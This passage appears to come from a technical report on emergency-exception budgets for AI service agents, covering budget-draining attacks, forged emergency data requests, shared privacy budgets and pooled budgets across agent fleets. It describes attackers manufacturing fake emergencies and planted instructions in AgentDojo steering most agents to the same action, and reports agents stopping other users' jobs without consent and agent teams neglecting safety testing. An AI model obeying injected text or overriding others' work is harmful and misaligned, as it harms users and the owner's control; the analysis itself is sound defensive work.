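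In the elastic scheme, an attacker can do some damage even with refused requests because these, like granted ones, increase how much of the budget later requests use. A genuine request soon after a burst of false ones could use several times the normal amount. The effect fades over time, but perhaps not before the emergency is over.

### Is an empty budget a safety problem?

Parkinson and colleagues describe draining a budget as "an availability attack, not a safety failure". An agent that has used up its budget returns to its normal limits, so the attacker gains no extra permissions. This argument is convincing for their coding agent, which can wait to repair a failing build until the owner answers or the budget refills.

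The argument assumes that an agent does no serious harm by doing less. Owners grant emergency exceptions because that assumption sometimes fails. If the agent's servers handled calls to an ambulance service, people could die because the budget had run out, even though the agent never exceeded its permissions. Even for an ordinary online shop, refusing the exception in a genuine emergency costs ten times as much as the worst mistaken use of it.

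The harm an action does can also depend on the setting. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) points out that in critical infrastructure, a manipulated recommendation can disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, turning an operational bug into a safety incident. Preventing an agent from reconnecting that sensor could do the same harm.

Parkinson and colleagues list task completion among their security objectives and budget draining among the attacks that need further study. Their scheme also passes requests to the owner when the budget can't cover them, which helps if she is available to respond. She can judge how much draining matters for her own agent by asking what would happen if the agent stayed within its normal limits until a person arrived. If someone could be hurt, the budget is part of a safety system and needs protection from draining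 as well as from overspending.

### Forged emergency data requests

Criminals have for years exploited an emergency exception meant for police. Technology companies usually require a warrant or subpoena before handing over a customer's data, but police can request data without one when someone is in danger. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that hackers were sending forged emergency requests from compromised police and government email accounts, which led a US senator to ask companies and agencies how often this happened. Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police in mid-2021, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022). Axios' *Apple, Meta gave info to hackers who forged legal request* (2022) adds that Snap received a similar forged request.

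A company that receives such a request faces much the same choice as the agent's owner. If it refuses, someone may die, but if it complies, it may give a customer's data to a criminal (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). The phone company Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023. It provided records in response to about 90% of all police demands, including ordinary ones.

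Checks have improved since then. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals use urgency to cut short a company's analysis, and advises companies that doubt a request to contact the authority named in it. PayPal refused one forgery that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number. Kodex, which screens police requests for technology firms, told KrebsOnSecurity that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year, or 30%, failed a second check. Some of these may have been genuine requests with faulty paperwork, so the figure does not show how many were forged.

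The fraud still continues. TechSpot reports that Charter Communications gave a customer's name, home address and phone numbers to an impostor within minutes in 2025. *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account* (Martin, 2026) describes a larger disclosure by the British financial company Revolut, including passport copies, bank statements and transaction histories. The fraudsters wrote from a real government address, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed them. The screening systems have become targets too. *Illicit Sale of US Police Department Accounts and Kodex Global Access* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) describes a seller offering access to Kodex's portal for $2,000.

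In these frauds, the person claiming an emergency also supplied the evidence for it. The service agent's owner has an advantage over the companies because she can measure the condition of her own servers, whereas Revolut can't see whether a stranger is in danger. She loses that advantage if the trigger relies on text that outsiders can write.

### Locked accounts and drained privacy budgets

Account lockouts show how a limit can work against the person it protects. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the FBI still recommends this to stop criminals from guessing. But anyone who knows a username can shut out the rightful user by entering wrong passwords. Lowering the limit from ten attempts to five stops guessing sooner, but it also halves the number of attempts needed to lock someone out. A single emergency budget has the same weakness, because it counts every use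 against the agent, whoever caused the emergency.

Designers of web browsers have had to solve a more complicated version of this problem. The Attribution API, a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), lets advertisers learn whether their ads lead to purchases without tracking individuals. Each report can reveal a little about the user, so the browser deducts that privacy loss from a budget and withholds the data once the budget is gone. Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Big Bird* that a separate budget for each advertiser doesn't fully protect privacy, because information can pass between advertisers. A budget shared by all advertisers solves this, but an attacker with many fake websites can drain it and leave honest advertisers with empty reports.

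Tholoniat and colleagues rejected several simpler limits. A cap on the number of requests would penalise honest sites for requests that reveal nothing. A rate limit over a short window would stop a burst but miss an attacker who drained the budget slowly, while a longer window would give the attacker another limit to exhaust.

Legitimate ad measurement needs two separate visits, because a person sees an ad on one site and later buys something on another. Big Bird therefore limits how much of the shared budget can pass through each site that shows ads and each site that sells. It also limits how many new sites one user action, such as a click, can bring in. If any of the quotas involved has too little left, the browser deducts nothing from the shared budget.

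The guarantee follows from these quotas. Let an attacker control M advertising sites with a quota of a each, and N selling sites with a quota of b each. The most the attacker can take from one device's budget for one day is:

drain ≤ min(M × a, N × b)

In the main tests, the shared budget was 8, a was 2, b was 1, and each user action could bring in two new sites. An attacker therefore needs at least eight selling sites and four user actions to drain the budget. Without quotas, eight fake sites and a single visit are enough. Attracting real visitors is harder than setting up fake sites. The resulting error in an advertiser's statistics grows at most in proportion to the number of daily device budgets the attacker drains.

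Tholoniat and colleagues simulated attacks using 30 days of real traffic released by the advertising company Criteo. The attacker controlled the ten busiest sites.

| Situation | Median error in advertisers' measurements |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.2% |
| Attack, shared budget without quotas | 48.5% |
| Attack, shared budget with quotas | 5.5% |
| Attack with quotas, by someone who knows every remaining quota | 28.6% |

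Increasing the number of fake sites from ten to a hundred did not help even the best-informed attacker. The size of the quotas mattered more. With a quota of 0.5 for each advertising site, the error rose to 14.0% without any attack, because the quota blocked honest reports. With a quota of 5, an ordinary attacker could raise the error to 20.1%. The W3C draft has adopted the algorithm but was still under review in August 2026.

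The guarantee protects the shared budget but not each site's own quota, which a malicious business partner could still exhaust. The service agent's owner also can't use the percentages to know what to expect, since she deals with a few emergencies a month rather than millions of ads. She can still copy the requirement that every use of the budget depend on something an attacker can't easily produce.

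### Defences and what they cost

For the service agent, the equivalent of a real visitor is evidence from a source that outsiders can't write to. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the fields a cloud provider records itself from those a client supplies. Software that links events would read only the provider's fields, and the model would receive the client's fields in shortened form, marked as data instead of instructions. The paper's prototype applies this separation in only one place. The owner could similarly use only her own health checks to determine whether the trigger has occurred, and use customers' error messages only to help find the cause.

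Requiring two independent sources to agree would make an emergency harder to fake, but it would also miss more real ones. If each source detects 95% of emergencies, requiring both raises the share missed from 5% to almost 10%. With two emergencies every 30 days, the additional misses would cost about $19,000. The owner could instead require a second source only after the agent has used half its budget, which would keep the first invocations quick and make the last three harder for an attacker to use up. Requiring stronger evidence doesn't help against an attacker who actually freezes the servers.

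Giving each trigger source its own budget limits how many invocations an attacker can use up by deceiving one source. Suppose genuine emergencies are detected equally often through health checks, error reports and security alerts. The owner keeps the total budget of six invocations but allows at most three from any one source. An attacker who can fake only error reports then uses up three invocations instead of six, and the expected loss from refusals falls from $400,000 to about $146,000. Most of the remaining loss comes from genuine emergencies that appear only in error reports, because the attacker has used up that quota. In a period without an attack, the quotas raise the expected loss from $1,200 to about $3,900, a small increase compared with what they save during an attack.

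Mohammadi found a similar benefit in the simulation of purchasing agents. When one workflow misbehaved, sub-budgets of 60% of the total raised a well-behaved workflow's throughput from 48% to 89%. A reserve for severe emergencies also helps, as long as the attacker can't fake their severity.

Counting alarms against whoever raised them would discourage false ones. Kodex does something similar by rating officials with a long record of valid requests above newcomers, and it suspended nearly 4,000 police users in one year. The owner could give each customer or outside monitoring service its own allowance of alarms and reduce it after a false one. However, this penalizes the wrong party if the attacker has stolen somebody's account, and it may discourage honest people from reporting an emergency they aren't sure about. It also has little effect on attackers who can easily create new accounts.

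The owner can return budget that was used on emergencies a reviewer has proved were fake. If she does this within a day for the four fake emergencies in the earlier example, the chance of running short drops from 32% to almost its normal level. But an attacker who tricked the agent into restarting healthy servers could repeat the trick with the restored budget. She should block the route the attacker used before returning anything, and the cap on total uses should still apply. Proving the deception also takes review time, and the attacker may have wanted to use up that time.

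Top-ups, which are extra approvals with their own limit, can restore service in the meantime. In Mohammadi's simulation, top-ups capped in each window restored 93% of the traffic that followed a burst. They added $75,000 of recorded exposure, compared with a normal tolerance of $250,000.

### Why a tighter cap is not enough

A cap of three limits the loss from misused invocations to $60,000, half the maximum under a cap of six. But a single manufactured emergency then leaves the agent with only two invocations, whereas it takes four to do that under a cap of six. The table shows the expected loss from refusals plus the loss from misuse, at $20,000 per manufactured emergency, if the attacker strikes at the start of the period.

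| Cap | Attacker can manufacture four emergencies | Attacker can manufacture any number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $460,000 | $460,000 |
| 6 | $188,000 | $520,000 |
| 13 | $80,000 | $660,000 |

A high cap works much better than a low one against an attacker with limited means, but worse against an attacker without such limits. The best cap therefore depends on how many emergencies an attacker can manufacture, which the owner rarely knows. Better evidence and separate budgets reduce that number, which makes a higher cap safer.

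Reducing the harm from each invocation also eases the dilemma. If the agent must check the results after every ten restarts, a mistaken invocation costs at most $5,000. With a cap of 13, the expected loss is about $20,000 against the limited attacker and about $465,000 against the unlimited one. The latter is almost the same as the worst-case loss with a cap of three. Reviewing 13 unrelated invocations would still take 78 hours, so an attacker who can't cause much damage could occupy the owner's engineers for two weeks.

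## How should many agents share a budget?

Suppose the owner of a large online service runs ten service agents, each looking after a different part of the service, and gives each agent its own cap on emergency exceptions. Each cap may be sensible by itself, but the total they allow rises with every agent she adds, while the loss she can bear and the hours she can spend on reviews stay the same. To stay within those limits, she has to cap the group's total.

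### Copies and sub-agents

A limit on the group needs a counter that outlasts any one agent. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that agents built on language models usually start up for a single task and disappear afterwards. If the counter is kept in the running program, a service agent that crashes after its sixth invocation gets six more when it restarts, and crashes are most likely during the outages that call for exceptions. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* notes that retries can also recreate a worker under a new identity.

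The budget should limit the total number of emergency exceptions that all of an owner's agents use. The owner can also set a smaller allowance for each task, but task allowances are not enough by themselves, because an agent that can open a second task would get a second budget.

Sub-agents should share their parent's budget too. In Wang's payment system, a sub-agent's limit comes out of what its parent has left, and the system deducts everything the sub-agent spends from the parent's budget. A person must sign for each new sub-agent, and a parent can't approve its sub-agent's requests. Nobody may be awake to sign at 3 a.m., so the service agent's owner would have to approve its sub-agents in advance.

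Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes that a sub-agent should inherit its parent's past use as well as its limit. Suppose the service agent has a limit of six invocations and has used four. A sub-agent that inherits only the limit can make six more. If it also inherits the four already used, it can make two. At each handover, permissions and limits can never increase, and recorded use can never decrease. Muruaga proves from this that the damage a sub-agent can do never exceeds the damage its parent can do.

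That guarantee compares one sub-agent with its parent. If the service agent creates three sub-agents and each keeps a separate count starting from four, they can make six more invocations between them. Ye and Tan's rule closes this gap by limiting the sum:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

B is the parent's budget and each b is one sub-agent's share. Ye and Tan tested the rule on a team of three research agents. In 50 runs, the shares never added up to more than the total. However, one agent used 56,000 tokens when its share was 40,000, because the system could count the tokens in each model call only after the call had finished. Emergency exceptions don't have this problem if the system counts each one before it begins.

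### What pooling saves

Suppose each of the ten agents meets an average of 0.2 genuine emergencies in 30 days, so the group averages two. If emergencies are independent, the chance that a particular agent needs more than two exceptions is:

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.11%

With separate budgets, the owner would therefore allow two exceptions per agent, or 20 in all. A shared budget limits only the group's total, which also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of two, and exceeds seven in about 0.11% of periods. A shared cap of seven is as reliable for the group as a cap of two is for one agent.

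The saving is even larger than this. With two exceptions each, the chance that at least one of the ten agents runs short is about 1.1%. To bring that chance below 0.11%, the owner would have to allow each agent three, or 30 in all.

Pooling works because busy agents can use what quiet ones leave unused. The group's average total need grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the standard deviation of that total grows only with the square root, so a larger group needs less spare capacity per agent. A hundred such agents would need a shared cap of 35, compared with a total of 200 if each had its own cap of two.

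The lower total also limits harm and review work. If each agent checks the result after every ten restarts, a mistaken invocation costs at most $5,000, so the group could lose up to $35,000 with a cap of seven and $100,000 with a cap of 20. Each review takes six hours, so seven reviews would take 42 of the 48 hours the owner's engineer can spare, while 20 would take 120.

### When one fault reaches every agent

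A common cause of emergencies can remove the whole saving from sharing a budget. Suppose every emergency comes from a fault, such as a bad update, that hits all ten agents at once, and that such faults occur on average 0.2 times in 30 days. Each agent still averages 0.2 emergencies and the group still averages two, but the group now needs exceptions ten at a time, so a shared cap of seven is too low whenever a fault occurs. To bring the chance of running short back to 0.11%, the owner needs a cap of 20, the same total as with separate budgets.

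| Share of emergencies that hit all ten agents | Chance that a shared cap of seven is too low |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11% |
| One in ten | 2.0% |
| Half | 9.5% |
| All | 18% |

The owner can't see this by studying the agents one at a time, because each agent's log has the same average in every row. She has to compare the logs and check whether the invocations happened together.

Copies of one agent share a model and often read the same logs, so they may make the same mistake at the same time. They can then invoke emergency exceptions at around the same time even when the real faults are spread out.

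### Fifty purchasing agents

Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler built the irreversibility budget for this problem. It rations actions that nobody can fully undo, such as payments and deletions, rather than emergency exceptions. The main test simulates one company's 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders, and the company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Partway through, a supplier's prices jump, and every agent has reason to buy at once. On average, the agents propose about 24 orders in the calm part of the day and 125 during the spike.

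The system charges each order for the loss likely to remain after cancellations and refunds. The company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but recovery varies, so the system charges the 95th-percentile loss, which is 52% of the value. An order for $15,000 therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, and a $250,000 budget covers 32 such orders. A trusted registry, not the agent, determines the charge. It identifies each action from the tool and the request, and charges anything it can't identify at the highest rate that might apply.

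The system charges every order to three nested accounts, one each for the agent, its workflow (the group of agents doing one job) and the company. It checks all three and reserves the charge in a single step before the order goes out. If any account has too little left, it refuses the order.

| Number of agents | Average loss with individual limits | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
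| 10 | Within the tolerance | About 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | About 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 times |

With 50 agents, every order was approved under the individual limits and the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, but it never did so under the shared budget. Under the individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance more often with larger fleets because the set-up kept the tolerance at $250,000 as the number of buyers grew. Many real owners are in the same position, since starting another copy of an agent doesn't give a company more money.

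A circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the tolerance worked less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the loss figures arrived instantly, and at 2.2 times when they arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the price spike lasted. The individual limits also failed when an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small transactions. They let the entire transfer through, while the shared budget admitted $459,000 of it however finely the attacker split it. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

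The shared budget led to lost business. When it equaled the tolerance, it let through all the routine orders before the spike but only 14% of the orders during it, and then blocked ordinary orders until the next refill. A budget half that size still let through 93% of the routine orders before the spike. The risk of excessive losses began to rise once the budget passed 1.5 times the tolerance. Giving each workflow its own sub-budget recovered much of the lost work, as did letting an outside authority approve up to 50 further orders in each period.

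### Shared triggers and wrong prices

For a mixture of refundable and final purchases, charging the budget the correct amount for each type let through 1.8 times as much value as capping the face value of orders. But when colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs.

A shared trigger can make charges wrong even if they were right the day before. In one test, the price spike also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although nothing looked wrong in the accounts. Raising the charges during the spike helped only if the system reacted almost at once. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a delay of ten, raising them did not help.

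To find out whether real agents act together in this way, Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo, two public tests of agents. In AgentDojo, the testers plant a malicious instruction where agents will read it while working on various tasks. On average, 84% of the runs that shared a planted instruction led to the same external action, and the lowest share for any of the 35 instructions was 48%. Agents with different tasks can therefore stop being independent once they read the same source, though the figures don't measure how many agents in a working fleet would read it, because every run contained the planted text. If ten service agents reacted to a false line in a shared log at the average rate, about eight would ask for an exception, enough to empty a pool of seven.

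The same accounting works for emergency exceptions. One total should cover all the agents, and the system should reserve each use before the agent acts. The percentages and the attitude to bursts do not carry over. The purchasing budget does its job when it blocks 86% of a buying rush, but blocking most of ten agents during a real outage could be the most harmful mistake the owner's system makes. Mohammadi suggests higher charges when many agents respond to one trigger. For the service agents, that would make each exception use the most budget when a widespread fault makes exceptions most necessary.

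The owner could instead let one agent go first and see whether its restarts help, but the check has to be fast. Suppose each of ten agents has forty frozen servers. After the other nine agents have restarted five each under their normal limits, they still have 315 frozen servers between them, which cost $8,400 a minute. If all ten agents have made the same wrong diagnosis, waiting prevents nine mistakes that could cost up to $45,000 in total. A one-minute wait is worthwhile if the chance of a shared mistake is above 16%, and a five-minute wait only if it is above 48%.

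### When nobody takes charge

Economists expect people to overuse a shared resource, because each user gains from taking more while the whole group shares the loss. A shared emergency budget is prone to the same overuse if each agent has been trained to value quick repairs of its own servers. Experiments with groups of agents show another failure, in which no agent takes charge of the resource.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of four to sixteen agents a shared overnight allowance of tokens that was too small for all their jobs. Each agent served a different user and could message the others. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. Groups of Claude Opus 5 agents averaged 30%, while a single Opus 5 agent serving all the users averaged 64%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

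As groups grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those counts come from an AI judge that nobody had checked against human opinion. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it, which suggests that a lack of priorities hurt the groups more than a lack of restraint.

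Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the Claude groups' scores at every size. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the single agent. But a lead without such instructions lowered the Opus 5 group's score from 65% to 38% in another test, where four agents had to share one machine for checking code before a software release. In that test, agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached 97% with no lead.

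Those agents worked for different users, while the ten service agents have one owner and one goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a common goal doesn't solve the problem. They had either a single agent or a team of nine write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software could not meet both its safety target and its cost target, so the agents had to choose between them. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so an owner can't assume that a team that behaves well on one job will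 behave well on another.

The teams tested the finished sepsis software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Together these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the second task. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for them, with the power to change any part of the work.

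Neither experiment involved emergency exceptions, but similar agents could easily treat a shared emergency budget the same way. Ten service agents might all see a failing database and each leave the diagnosis to another. The owner can write down in advance which parts of the service come first, and make one agent responsible for ranking requests when the budget is low. That agent should have no control over the counter, so that if it is mistaken or hijacked, it can waste the budget but can't increase it.

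Agents that share a budget need a ranking even when they all have the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. Once they knew that the first service had completed a job, all nine sometimes chose it and left the second idle. If ten copies of an agent learn that one exception remains, they could likewise all request it or all hold back.

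### Pooled, divided and nested budgets

A simple pool has two more weaknesses. One agent in a loop can use all seven exceptions in a single night, and an agent that loses contact with the shared counter can't use any. The second weakness has no technical fix. Suppose one exception remains and a network fault cuts two agents off from each other. Neither can tell whether the other has just used the exception, so if the system lets both act, they can use it twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proves that isolated agents can act safely only on shares set aside for each of them beforehand. Since network faults cause many emergencies, this is a good reason to divide at least part of the budget.

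Dividing the whole budget among agents wastes capacity, as Khan's test with three sub-agents illustrates. Each sub-agent had to reserve 31 units before it could call a model. A shared budget of 60 units, with a proper lock, let one proceed. Splitting the same budget equally gave each sub-agent 20 units, so none could proceed. An equal split of 100 units gave each one 33, and all three proceeded. Emergency exceptions are even harder to divide, because seven exceptions are too few for ten agents to get one each.

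Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% of a budget and dividing the rest equally, by expected need, or by what the agents request. Shares based on requests would give the service agents a reason to exaggerate, so expected need is the better basis here. Because all ten expect the same number of emergencies, the owner could give each agent one exception and keep three more in a pool. The table compares this with the alternatives.

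| Arrangement | Total | Some agent runs short, independent faults | Some agent runs short, every fault hits all ten | Left for the other nine if one agent loops | Available to an agent cut off from the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for each agent | 20 | 1.1% | 0.11% | Two each | Up to two |
| Seven shared | 7 | 0.11% | 18% | None | None |
| Seven shared, at most three per agent | 7 | 0.16% | 18% | Four to share | None |
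| One each and three shared | 13 | 0.03% | 1.8% | One each | Up to one |

The last two arrangements are both nested, since the system charges each invocation to the agent's account and to the owner's. A ceiling of three stops one agent from taking everything, but an agent that asks late is guaranteed an exception only if it has a share of its own. The combined arrangement can cover one fault that hits all ten agents, and its worst loss of $65,000 is within the $100,000 the owner can bear. Thirteen unrelated reviews would take 78 hours, more than her engineer can spare. But the group is most likely to need that many exceptions when one fault hits every agent, and the engineer can then do much of the review together.

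The pool of seven with a ceiling is cheaper and almost as reliable if faults nearly always affect one agent at a time. If most faults affect all the agents at once, giving each agent two is safest for the service, though it leaves no margin below the $100,000.

Ye and Tan also let agents return unused budget to the pool. This is safe only when the agent has finished. If an agent orders a restart and then stops responding, the system can't yet give that agent's exception to another, because the delayed order may still arrive.
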